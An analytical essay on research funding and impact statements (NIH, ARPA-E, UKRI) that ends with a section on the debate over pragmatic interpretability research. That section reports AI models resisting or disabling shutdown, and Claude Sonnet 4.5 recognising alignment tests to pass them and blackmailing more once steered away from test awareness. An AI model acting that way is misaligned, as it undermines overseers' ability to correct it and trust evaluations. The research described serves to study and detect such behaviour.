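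The same three economists later studied applicants to the ERC, which judges scientific excellence without asking about practical impact. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), they reported that applicants who had previously published highly novel papers were less likely to win grants, mainly among early-career scientists. Removing the impact criterion evidently does not make a funder favor unusual research. An impact criterion could still make grant committees more cautious, but it can't explain all the caution critics see in them.

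### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

Premise 2 also depends on how readily scientists change their work to suit a funder. The NIH sometimes requests research on a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside about $2–3 million for it. The economist Kyle Myers used these requests to study how scientists weigh money against staying close to their previous research.

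A figure in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows that scientists were far more likely to apply if a request for applications resembled their earlier publications. The effect of being in the top 1 per cent for similarity was roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Offering more money also attracted applicants, but had a much smaller effect.

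*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) used these choices to estimate how large a grant would make a scientist willing to change topic. For a new project that differed from earlier work by 30 per cent, a common change in the data, the estimate was roughly $4 million, more than the NIH paid under any of its common types of grant. Myers also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

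The $4 million pays for research as well as for giving it direction. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and that this might more than offset the extra expense. The expected value of a directed project, *D* in the formula for net loss, would then be higher than the cost of redirection suggests.

These results make it doubtful that a rule asking only for a likely benefit would lead many scientists to change subjects. A scientist who won't move to a new topic for $2 million is unlikely to do so because of a required page about impact, and is much more likely to describe the same work differently. A rule in which officials list the acceptable outcomes, as in the European work programmes, could have a larger effect by changing who applies. Scientists already working on the listed outcomes would apply, and those working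 on remote subjects would stay away.

However, Myers measured movement between topics, and a researcher can become more cautious without changing topic. A chemist who expects questions about usefulness might choose a reliable method over a strange one while still studying the same reaction. That change could be easy for the chemist, and the NIH data wouldn't show it if both methods led to papers with the same keywords.

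### Agencies with a mission

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, controls its projects much more closely than the NIH controls most of its grants. Its programme directors choose a technical problem, set targets for cost or performance, and can stop a project that misses its milestones. Applicants also have to consider how their technology could reach the market. If this kind of direction usually damaged research, ARPA-E should have produced little new science.

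Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti (2018) compared nearly 4,000 awards that the U.S. Department of Energy had made since 2009. ARPA-E awards had at least five times the odds of producing both a scientific paper and a patent as similar awards from other parts of the department. The researchers found no sign that the patents came at the expense of scientific publications.

In a later study, Goldstein and other colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. These start-ups patented more than rejected applicants, firms in a related government programme and other clean-technology start-ups. They also did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other clean-technology start-ups. The sample was small. ARPA-E had also presumably tried to reject the weakest applicants, so the funded start-ups' advantage over them may reflect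 good selection as much as useful support.

Like HHMI, ARPA-E differs from other funders in several ways, so its success can't be credited to requiring a route to impact alone. The two organisations take nearly opposite views on how much a funder should direct research, yet both compare well with conventional funders. This may be because both rely heavily on one person's judgement, the scientist's at HHMI and the programme director's at ARPA-E, and less on a panel's average score, which tends to favour proposals that nobody strongly dislikes.

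The US Air Force provides a cleaner comparison. For years it asked small companies to develop particular technologies, and in 2018 it also began inviting them to propose any technology that it might find useful. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong compared companies that scored just above and just below the cut-off for an award. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital and later military contracts, whereas winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. The open competitions also drew younger companies with less experience of defence work, so the type of applicant may explain some of the difference.

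Companies in the open competitions still had to show that their technology could be useful. The first award was small and gave them about three months to find somebody in the Air Force who wanted the technology, so they could work out much of their route to impact after receiving money, with help from possible users. The companies were developing products, not doing basic research, but the comparison is relevant because it separates asking applicants to show a use from telling them which technology to develop.

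### Lotteries and the missing trial

A few funders have reduced their reliance on forecasts by drawing lots. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. Panels check only whether an idea is workable and could transform health research or care, and the council then draws lots among the proposals that pass. The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science, has drawn lots among suitable applications for its small grants since 2022. When Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants, 63 per cent of the 126 who replied favoured a lottery for those grants, but only 40 per cent favoured one for other kinds of grant.

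Applicants to New Zealand's grant lottery still have to argue that their idea could be transformative, so a lottery doesn't remove the demand for a route to impact. It does allow a fair comparison between scientists who receive a grant and equally qualified scientists who don't. But both groups wrote their proposals under the same rule, so comparing them shows the effect of the money, not the rule. A rule change that applies to everybody leaves no comparison group, as happened when the British research councils dropped Pathways to Impact for all their applicants at once.

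A funder could test the effect of requiring a route to impact with a randomized experiment. In a proposal published by Brookings, Myers (2023) suggests that the NIH appoint a chief economist to help run experiments on its own policies, and this requirement would be a good one to test. The funder could write three versions of the same call: one with no question about impact, one that asks for a broad area of benefit and likely users, and one that asks for detailed steps. It should assign the versions by university, because colleagues would compare forms, and it should record who decides not to apply. Assessors who don't know which version an applicant received could then judge how exploratory each project is.

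Measuring how the impact section affects reviewers requires a separate experiment. The funder could take proposals that include the section, remove it from half of the copies, and assign the copies to reviewers at random. If exploratory proposals did relatively worse when reviewers saw the section, the section would be affecting selection. If they scored the same with and without it, any effect of the requirement would have to come from what scientists had chosen to propose. This experiment would be fairly cheap. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) describes a field experiment of similar size, in which 354 evaluators assessed 101 solutions to a NASA robotics challenge.

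Suppose 30 per cent of proposals are exploratory when the form has no impact question. The funder would need about 1,250 proposals for each of the three versions, or 3,750 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 25 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Assigning versions by university would increase the number, because proposals from the same university tend to be similar. For comparison, 3,750 is about 4 per cent of the 89,000 applications that Boudreau and colleagues say the NIH and NSF evaluate each year.

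Premise 3, that the lost projects are worth more than the direction gained, would be far harder to test. Detecting the difference between success rates of 2 per cent and 1.5 per cent, as in the earlier example, would take nearly 11,000 funded projects in each group. The funder could then have to wait decades for the benefits.

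## What applicants and reviewers say about impact statements

No randomized trial has tested how people respond to the requirement, so the best evidence comes from people who have worked under it. From 2009 to 2020 the British research councils asked almost every applicant to describe a route to impact. Researchers have since interviewed and surveyed the scientists who wrote such statements and the reviewers who judged them, in Britain and elsewhere.

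### Pathways to Impact, 2009–2020

The rule grew out of the Warry report, a 2006 review that urged the councils to consider likely impact when choosing projects. According to *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* (Chubb, 2017), the councils began asking for "impact plans" in 2007. Academics objected that nobody could predict impact before doing the work. In 2009 the councils switched to Pathways to Impact, which focused less on forecasts and more on what applicants would do to help others use their results.

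Applicants had to write two documents, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. An Impact Summary of up to 4,000 characters described who outside academia would benefit and how. A two-page attachment explained how the applicants would engage with those people and bring about change. Applicants could also request money for these activities. The councils' definition of impact included cultural enrichment and a better quality of life.

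Research excellence remained the main criterion, and applicants who saw no route to impact could use the attachment to explain why. But the councils expected the "vast majority" of proposals to have one, and the few exceptions had to "fully justify" the lack of a route, according to guidance quoted in *Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016). A pure mathematician could therefore admit to seeing no route without breaking the rules, but had to ask for an exception in a competition that most applicants would lose.

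Donald Braben, a scientist who campaigned for academic freedom, led the opposition to the impact requirement. In 2009 he and other eminent scientists published an open letter against it. They argued that Michael Faraday would not have discovered electromagnetic induction under such a requirement, and that politicians should leave funding decisions to researchers. Braben also predicted that it would make applicants lie. *Blue skies, impacts, and peer review* (Holbrook and Hrotic, 2013) reports that protesters in Britain and Canada later held mock funerals for science.

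UKRI, which had taken over the councils in 2018, decided in December 2019 to drop both documents. Research Professional News revealed the decision the following month after seeing an internal memo. *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela, 2020) quotes UKRI's staff as having written that in most cases the information did not "enable us to make better funding decisions". The requirement ended on 1 March 2020.

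UKRI gave other reasons in public. EPSRC (2020), the engineering and physical sciences council, told its reviewers that the rule had helped to change research culture and that applicants now considered impact throughout their proposals, so a separate section was unnecessary. It added that dropping the section would reduce bureaucracy. When the government announced a trial of simpler applications, it said that scientists would no longer have to "precisely forecast" the benefits of unpredictable projects, as Science|Business reported.

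Only the government conceded, in giving its reason, that requiring forecasts asked too much of applicants. The internal and official reasons are compatible, because if every applicant has learned to write a competent plan, the plans will look alike and be little help in choosing between projects. EPSRC's procedure suggests that a poor statement often didn't prevent funding. When a panel judged a statement unsatisfactory, EPSRC used to return it before funding the proposal, apparently so that the applicant could improve it.

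EPSRC's new criteria still required reviewers to judge whether a proposal's approach to achieving impact was appropriate. This was part of the proposal's quality, the most important criterion. The second most important was national importance, which could mean helping other disciplines, addressing a challenge for society or contributing to future economic success. Applicants no longer had to write a separate plan but could still lose marks for a weak route to impact. The wording of the criteria alone doesn't show whether reviewers became more lenient.

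### British and American rules in 2026

UKRI began consulting on the role of impact in applications in January 2022, according to Research Professional News. The standard application form it introduced over the next few years included impact in general questions about a project's aims and methods. UKRI now plans to apply different standards to different parts of its budget. Its chief executive writes in *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI’s budget between 2026 and 2030* that UKRI will value curiosity-driven research for its novelty and excellence. For research on society's priorities, it may also consider social impact and the applicants' record of delivering results.

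The government allocated UKRI £38.6 billion for the four financial years from April 2026, according to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) reports that £14.5 billion of this, about 38 per cent, is for curiosity-driven and foundational research. That sum includes the universities' block grants, and UKRI may adjust its budgets during the four years, so this funding is less firmly protected than it sounds.

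A scientist with an unusual idea may care more about the money for projects that applicants propose themselves. Chapman says this will rise by about 11 per cent in a year, from £737 million to £815 million. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* reports that UKRI has £9.2 billion for 2026–27, so this money will still be only about 9 per cent of the total. Rathbone calculates that curiosity-driven research is getting a smaller share of that year's increase than the other main parts of the budget. Some researchers fear a cut after inflation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*.

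The US NSF has kept its Broader Impacts criterion. In April 2025 it added that activities to widen participation in science must be open to all Americans and not favour some groups over others. That August, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to have senior appointees check that discretionary grants advance the president's priorities where applicable. Peer reviewers could still advise, but the appointees were not to defer to them routinely. An American applicant may therefore have to satisfy both reviewers who accept almost any public benefit and officials who accept a much narrower range.

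### What applicants admitted

The best-known evidence on how applicants complete these forms comes from Chubb and Watermeyer (2016), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*. They analysed interviews with 50 mostly senior academics at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, where funders also asked about expected benefits. All 50 had written impact statements, and some had reviewed them.

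Many described embellishment as normal. A British chemistry professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." An Australian philosopher thought it virtually impossible to apply to the Australian Research Council without lying. Others called the statements charades or made-up stories, and said competition for grants left them little choice. One Australian professor thought that anyone too principled to bend the rules would be in trouble with their head of department.

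Not all of them thought this was dishonest. An Australian soil scientist said that colleagues in pure mathematics would have to use some imagination to show how their research fitted into a bigger picture, but that this wasn't lying. A British computer scientist thought that the impact statement might be separate from the research, and that exaggerating in it therefore need not compromise the integrity of the research. Academics in health, engineering and environmental research often didn't need to invent anything, because they had chosen their projects in order to be useful.

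Some of the anger may have come from misunderstanding the rule. Chubb points out that the British councils asked for possible contributions, whereas many academics thought they had to promise actual results. Some academics replied that explaining who would benefit and how amounted to promising results. They had a point, since a list of beneficiaries is at least a vague forecast. But applicants can write such a list honestly if they are allowed to say that the benefits may never arrive.

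Times Higher Education reported the findings as evidence that academics "routinely lie and exaggerate". Chubb and Watermeyer later complained that headlines about their research had been sensationalist. Interviews at two universities can't show how common embellishment was, and people may exaggerate their cynicism to a sympathetic interviewer. Yaqub and colleagues also found a 76 per cent match between predicted and claimed impact among successful British projects, which suggests that impact statements were not entirely invented.

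Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, responded that only a few proposals had gone too far and that expert reviewers could tell plausible claims from fictitious ones. The interviews give some reason to doubt this. A British lecturer in languages said some applicants ignored the question and wrote only about influencing their colleagues, while others wrote things she didn't believe. A physicist who had seen such claims said he couldn't tell whether they were true. Even a reviewer who suspects exaggeration may not know how much to deduct, particularly if the other applicants seem to be exaggerating too.

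### Whether the research itself changed

Embellishment is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it appears. The chemist who spoke of telling lies was describing a way to get basic science funded. If every applicant succeeded this way, the requirement would displace no exploratory projects, and *n* in the formula for net loss would be zero. The harm would be the time spent writing and reading the statements, and whatever scientists and the public lose when dishonesty becomes routine. Embellishing a statement to keep a project fits Myers's evidence that scientists are reluctant to change topic.

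Other academics said they had changed their research. *Interrogate your reasons for engaging in impact* (Reed and Chubb, 2018) summarises a study of 51 interviews conducted in the two countries between 2011 and 2013. A mathematician admitted being pushed somewhat towards "more shallow and more directly applicable research". An archaeologist said that choosing questions to meet practical needs could lead to tedious work that nobody would publish. A psychologist had been doing poor research because they believed funders wanted it.

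The psychologist's mistake matters because British funders had always given research excellence more weight than impact. If applicants think reviewers care about impact, a requirement can therefore displace exploratory projects even when reviewers ignore it. Of the 51, those who had served as reviewers were more likely to say that researchers could still follow their own interests, which suggests that some of the pressure came from rumour.

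Reed and Chubb also worry about motivation. Psychologists use the term "crowding out" when a reward or penalty weakens someone's own reasons for doing something. For example, some people who would give blood for nothing may stop if they are paid and the payments then end. A British philosopher complained that funders were measuring and distorting things that academics had been happy to do anyway. If many academics felt this way, the requirement could reduce public engagement even if it didn't affect basic research.

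Some of the academics, however, thought that considering impact had improved their work by bringing disciplines together, and many felt a duty to be useful to the taxpayers who supported them. In Australia, some applied scientists hoped that the new emphasis on impact would earn them more respect. One chemical engineer said their university "values discovery over everything else". At such a university, a demand for impact could partly correct an existing bias toward discovery.

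Reed and Chubb conclude that the ways the requirement might harm research are "credible if not proven". They found little evidence beyond anecdote that it greatly affects funding decisions, and even less that it lowers the quality of research. The interviews took place within a few years of the requirement's introduction, when it was still unfamiliar and many academics were hostile to it.

Interviews are good evidence that applicants felt under strain and that some gamed the rule. They can't show how much basic research was lost, because the interviewers had no record of what the same people would have proposed without the rule. Even the mathematician who spoke of a push towards more applicable research described it as only "a bit". Estimating *n* would require a count of abandoned projects, and estimating *E* would also require some idea of their value.

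### What reviewers reward

An impact requirement can also affect exploratory research through reviewers' preferences. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *How to evaluate ex ante impact*, analysed reviewers' comments on impact from the 2016 round of a grant programme run by Science Foundation Ireland, then the country's main science funder. The call for proposals defined impact broadly, to include business partnerships, health, quality of life and creative work.

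Reviewers favoured short-term and tangible benefits, particularly commercial ones, even though the definition of impact didn't require this. They also wrote more concretely about what applicants planned to do than about the results that might follow. Many discussed benefits to science in a section meant for benefits to the economy and society. Some said they couldn't judge long-term impact because it would depend on what the research found.

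A broad rule could plausibly become a narrow one when reviewers apply it. Suppose two applicants describe their routes honestly. One expects to license a sensor to a manufacturer within three years, and the other hopes to understand a class of materials that might improve many sensors in 20 years. A reviewer can check whether the first applicant has a manufacturer and a sensible timetable, but can do little with the second statement except agree that it sounds reasonable. The first applicant will probably get the more enthusiastic review, whichever project has the larger expected benefit.

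Ma and colleagues studied reviewers' comments, and reviewers who praise a project's commercial partner don't necessarily give the project a higher overall score. Preferring early benefits can be right when a problem is urgent, but it is a mistake to prefer them only because they are easier to assess.

Ma argues that funders should ask for forecasts of impact mainly in programmes with specific, short-term goals, such as developing a product with a company. For exploratory research, Ma would have reviewers judge applicants' existing partnerships and their plans for reaching possible users, such as seminars with industry. This would reduce guesswork, but reviewers can tell little from a well-planned seminar series about whether the findings will be worth hearing. Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela would have reviewers check whether a project draws on users' knowledge from the start. That could help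 reviewers spot an impact section added at the last minute, but it would put exploratory researchers at a disadvantage because they often don't yet know their users.

### Inability or unwillingness to judge impact

Scientists often say that they can't judge the benefits of research to society. In 2010, Holbrook and Hrotic tested this claim in an online survey of people connected with several funders, along with some who had never worked as academics. The survey distinguished the intrinsic value of research (knowledge for its own sake) from its instrumental value (usefulness for some other goal). The table gives the average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as neutral.

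| Group | People | Comfortable assessing intrinsic value | Comfortable assessing instrumental value | Intrinsic value is extremely important in funding decisions | Instrumental value is extremely important in funding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 141 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| NIH | 85 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| European Commission | 77 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Canada's natural sciences and engineering council | 54 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
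| Non-academics | 71 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Every group was fairly comfortable assessing usefulness, though slightly more comfortable assessing intrinsic value. The groups differed more over whether usefulness should count, but in every group the gap between the two kinds of value was roughly twice as large for importance as for comfort. Among people connected with the NSF, for example, the gap was 1.6 points for importance and 0.8 for comfort. Holbrook and Hrotic therefore suggest that scientists resist impact criteria more because they don't want to judge impact than because they feel unable to.

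Their explanation would account for why the British councils failed to satisfy critics by making the forecasts less prescriptive. But some of the apparent unwillingness may be doubt about forecasts, because the survey's statements about comfort did not specify whether the research had already been done. Somebody could be comfortable judging the usefulness of a finished vaccine and still think it foolish to forecast the uses of an unfinished theory. All the groups in the same survey agreed, with averages from 5.6 to 6.2, that the connections between research and its benefits are rarely predictable. People who feel able to judge usefulness may also judge it inaccurately.

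The answers also varied with the funder. People connected with the European Commission were the only group to lean towards the view that research must focus on problems in order to benefit society, averaging 4.4. They were also less opposed than the others to giving impact a fixed weight, as the Commission did. Familiarity may have made them more tolerant, or scientists who disliked the rules may have avoided the Commission's programmes. NIH respondents were no keener on focusing on problems than NSF respondents (both averaged 3.3), although the NIH exists to improve health.

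All these comparisons are tentative. The 428 people were recruited through personal invitations, mailing lists and a Facebook advertisement, so they aren't representative of their agencies. Because this was a convenience sample, Holbrook and Hrotic did not run significance tests. They expected critics of peer review to be especially likely to respond. More than 80 per cent of the non-academics had a graduate degree.

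They also warned scientists that if they refused to define the impact of their research, somebody else would do it for them. The American order of 2025 partly did this by giving political appointees a say in whether research serves the right goals. Scientists who dislike explaining to other scientists how their work is useful may dislike having political appointees judge it even more.

### Who is kept out

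When applicants can invent a convincing route to impact, the requirement mainly penalises those who admit they don't have one. Suppose 100 people apply for grants, of whom 40 have a real route and 60 are doing exploratory work without one. Of those 60, 50 invent a route and ten admit they have none. If reviewers believe every route and reject anyone without one, they exclude only those ten. The share of applicants with no real route then falls only from 60 to 56 per cent.

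The requirement would work better if reviewers could recognise invented routes. If they caught half of them, the share of remaining applicants without a real route would fall to 38 per cent. Byrne believed that reviewers were good at this, but nobody seems to have tested whether they can separate real routes from invented ones. Even if reviewers caught every invented route, the funder would learn only which applicants had a real one. The requirement would still exclude valuable exploratory projects along with worthless ones, and let through dull projects with an obvious use.

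Inventing a route to impact also takes skill and help. Reed and Chubb note that many British universities hired specialist staff to support researchers with impact. An applicant with a good adviser can probably produce a more polished statement than an equally able scientist without one. Reviewers who reward polish may therefore be rewarding the adviser's work.

The simplest remedy is to let applicants say honestly, without penalty, that they have no route to impact. The British councils allowed this answer but presented it as a rare exception that needed a full justification. A funder could instead offer "no specific use in view" as an ordinary answer and tell reviewers not to deduct marks for it. It could then publish the success rates of applicants who chose that answer, so that later applicants wouldn't have to rely on rumour. Some applicants with weak practical projects would no doubt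 claim that their work was exploratory, so the funder would still need another way to judge the quality of exploratory work.

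## The dispute over interpretability research

A funder required British applicants to write impact statements, but in mechanistic interpretability the strongest call for a route to impact came from researchers disappointed with their own progress. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now looks for problems that people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, to arrive safely. It wants more interpretability researchers to do the same.

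The advice is optional, but the team also supervises newcomers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so its working rules could easily become an informal norm that young researchers feel they must follow.

### Proxy tasks and time limits

In what the team calls a focused project, the researcher begins with a theory of impact and uses it to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI. The researcher usually can't test that goal directly because it concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Nanda and colleagues suggest asking whether success at the task would persuade the researcher that they had moved closer to the North Star, and choosing a different task if it would not.

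Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked this way in a MATS project on fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. Training examples sometimes contain misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Their North Star was to control what a model learns despite such cues. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning a cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by removing the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept. They knew the goal throughout but had to search for the method, like the team in the earlier example that wants to clean polluted soil.

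The team's "exploratory" projects are driven by curiosity and need no theory of impact at the start. The researcher begins in a "robustly useful setting", such as real cases of a model deceiving people, that looks valuable from several points of view. The exploration has a time limit. The team aims to see early signs of progress within two weeks, though it accepts that slower experiments need longer. The researcher then looks for a proxy task that could test whether the findings are real and matter. If there isn't one, the team recommends a single time-limited extension and then moving on.

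Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's project shows how the final check can work. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from, by measuring how differently the two predicted each word of the reasoning model's text. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. After "Wait", the ordinary model could continue the correction fairly well. Perhaps it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points. To test this, they used the ordinary model to generate the text and the reasoning model to determine when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

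Venhoff and Arcuschin could not have described that test in advance, and the team's rules didn't require them to. Researchers may choose a proxy task to fit what they have already found, and correctly predicting how a model will behave can be enough. This requirement is much weaker than a British impact statement or a European pathway. But it is stricter about time, because these researchers may have to justify continuing after two weeks, while a funder's grant usually lasts for years.

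The team also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal workings. Palisade, a research group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

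### The experience with sparse autoencoders

Much of the team's argument comes from the year it spent on sparse autoencoders. At each stage, a neural network produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and that these patterns overlap.

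A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these patterns. It approximates the activations *x* as a sum,

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a pattern from a dictionary that the autoencoder learns, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the network has neurons, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one piece of text. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to a concept a person could recognise, such as a particular city.

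Researchers judged an autoencoder by how few entries it used and how accurately it rebuilt the activations. They measured accuracy by putting the rebuilt activations back into the original model and checking how much worse it became at predicting text. Google DeepMind's team found designs that scored better, but couldn't tell what the improvement meant. If an autoencoder loses 5 per cent of a model's performance, the missing part could be trivial detail or the reasoning that a safety researcher needs to see.

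The team learned more when it tried using autoencoders on specific tasks. It expected probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, to cope better with unfamiliar data if they were built on an autoencoder's dictionary, but mostly they didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Nguyen and colleagues had a more favourable result when they used autoencoders to detect personal information, though other methods did better on English-only text.

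Autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying why models make things up when they came across dictionary entries that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing. By strengthening these entries, they could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar things or answer easy questions with "I don't know". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda (2025) said autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than much simpler methods at detecting or changing a known concept.

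*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) supports the team's complaint about the original measures. It notes that accurate reconstruction and sparsity are weak evidence about what structure a model has learned, and that proxy tasks address this problem.

None of this is strong evidence against curiosity-driven research, however. The team had spent those months improving a number that it hoped would lead to full understanding, rather than following whatever seemed puzzling, so the mistake was to direct research by a poor measure. One of the most useful discoveries came when two researchers noticed something they weren't looking for. Nanda and colleagues believe they would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks, and they may be right, but no comparable team used such tasks on the same problem over the same period.

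### The test that Claude recognised

The team's favourite success came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass.

A group led by Jack Lindsey used a method called steering to make the model less aware that it was in a test. They gave it one prompt suggesting a test and another suggesting a conversation with a real user, and recorded the activations *x* for each. The difference,

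*v* = *x*(test) − *x*(real),

is a rough representation of the idea "this is a test". They then subtracted this pattern from the model's activations while it took the alignment tests. Its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would provide cleaner representations of such concepts, did no better than this single pair of prompts.

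Subtracting the pattern could itself have caused some of the misbehaviour in the 8 per cent figure, because the pattern might contain ideas related to misbehaviour as well as to testing. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but say researchers have to check for it. They also consider current alignment tests highly contrived, so the figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves with ordinary users. It does show that the original result of 0 per cent did not justify confidence.

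Nanda and colleagues use the case to argue for proxy tasks, since suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 is a reasonable stand-in for suppressing it in more powerful models later. But Lindsey's group began with a question rather than a proxy task. Someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that real people were using it, and the model blackmailed more. The researchers tried several other patterns that stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't increase blackmail, so they had to keep experimenting to understand what was happening.

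A target could even have ruined the result. If the group had adjusted the steering to produce as much misbehaviour as possible, Anthropic could not have learned anything about the model from the misbehaviour rate. The researchers needed to optimise how well they suppressed test awareness, not the misbehaviour rate, and they could only make that distinction once they understood the problem fairly well.

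According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey and four others usually pick an interesting question or behaviour, try many things, and look for a practical task near the end to confirm what they have found. A project led by Christina Lu began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a definite goal before finding a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the character. This finding suggested practical tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended the project before anyone found the pattern.

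Nanda and colleagues accept this example but think few researchers are in Lindsey's position. His group can examine new models before almost anyone else, so it is likely to find something interesting, and its members have unusually good judgement about what to pursue. HHMI funds people rather than projects for a similar reason. Relying on judgement also makes the rule hard to apply, because newcomers have no record to show whether their judgement is good, and they can't develop it if they always have to stop after two weeks.

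### Whether there is too much basic science

The most important concession Nanda and colleagues make in the announcement is that basic science might have "heavier tails", meaning that more of its value comes from a few very large successes, and that strict time limits might sacrifice some of them. They want part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work, though members of the team disagree about how much. But they think the field already does more of this work than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. They therefore think the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose something more practical.

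These two claims are compatible. Suppose ten groups are searching for the same breakthrough and each has a one in ten chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. An eleventh group would raise it by only 3.5 percentage points, whereas the first group added ten. Basic research can thus be very valuable on average while more of it adds little. But if the eleventh group looks for a different breakthrough, it adds as much as the first. The value of more basic research therefore depends largely on whether curious researchers crowd into the same questions.

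Nanda and colleagues report a general impression that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven science, but they give no count. They also admit that they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Somebody could test the impression by classifying how the projects behind a year's interpretability papers began, though accidental findings often look planned in published papers. The field's enthusiasm for autoencoders is some evidence of crowding, but only in one method that had become fashionable.

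### Newton, Darwin and incremental progress

Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He expects that constantly thinking about theories of impact, comparative advantage and benefits within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He also gave what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of impact in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

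Newton's work is a weaker argument against requiring a route to impact than it seems. Charles II founded the observatory at Greenwich in 1675, 12 years before Newton published his laws of motion and gravity, largely to help sailors find their longitude. An astronomer trying to explain the Moon's motion in the 1680s could have named navigation as a likely benefit, though not satellites or most of modern engineering. Darwin's work is a stronger argument. He worked on natural selection for about 20 years before publishing it, and it is hard to think of a practical use that would have justified those years to an impatient funder.

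Ngo's examples are famous successes, so they can't show how often such research pays off, even if both men would have failed the test. His other claim, that thinking about impact narrows people's ambitions, is about the effect of the requirement itself. The British mathematician who felt pushed slightly towards more applicable research is some evidence for that claim.

Rohin Shah, whose discussions with Nanda had helped shape the announcement, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many safety researchers believe such work can greatly reduce the risk. His examples included monitoring a model's written reasoning and limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm (AI control).

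Shah's point about how progress usually happens doesn't rebut Ngo's point about how large the advances are. If 99 advances are worth 1 each and one breakthrough is worth 200, 99 per cent of advances are incremental, but the breakthrough provides two-thirds of the value. But a field can't plan a breakthrough, and the 99 smaller advances might be enough to prevent a disaster.

Later in the exchange, Ngo explained that he doesn't think deep understanding is the only thing that can save humanity. He wants more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise before having to rely on it. He thinks practical fixes might help, but only with luck, and could easily do harm. Shah thinks any approach could backfire, but that practical work substantially reduces risk overall. The example of Newton can't settle this disagreement, because it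 depends on how hard it will be to make powerful AI safe. Another commenter doubted curiosity because it had also helped to create dangerous AI.

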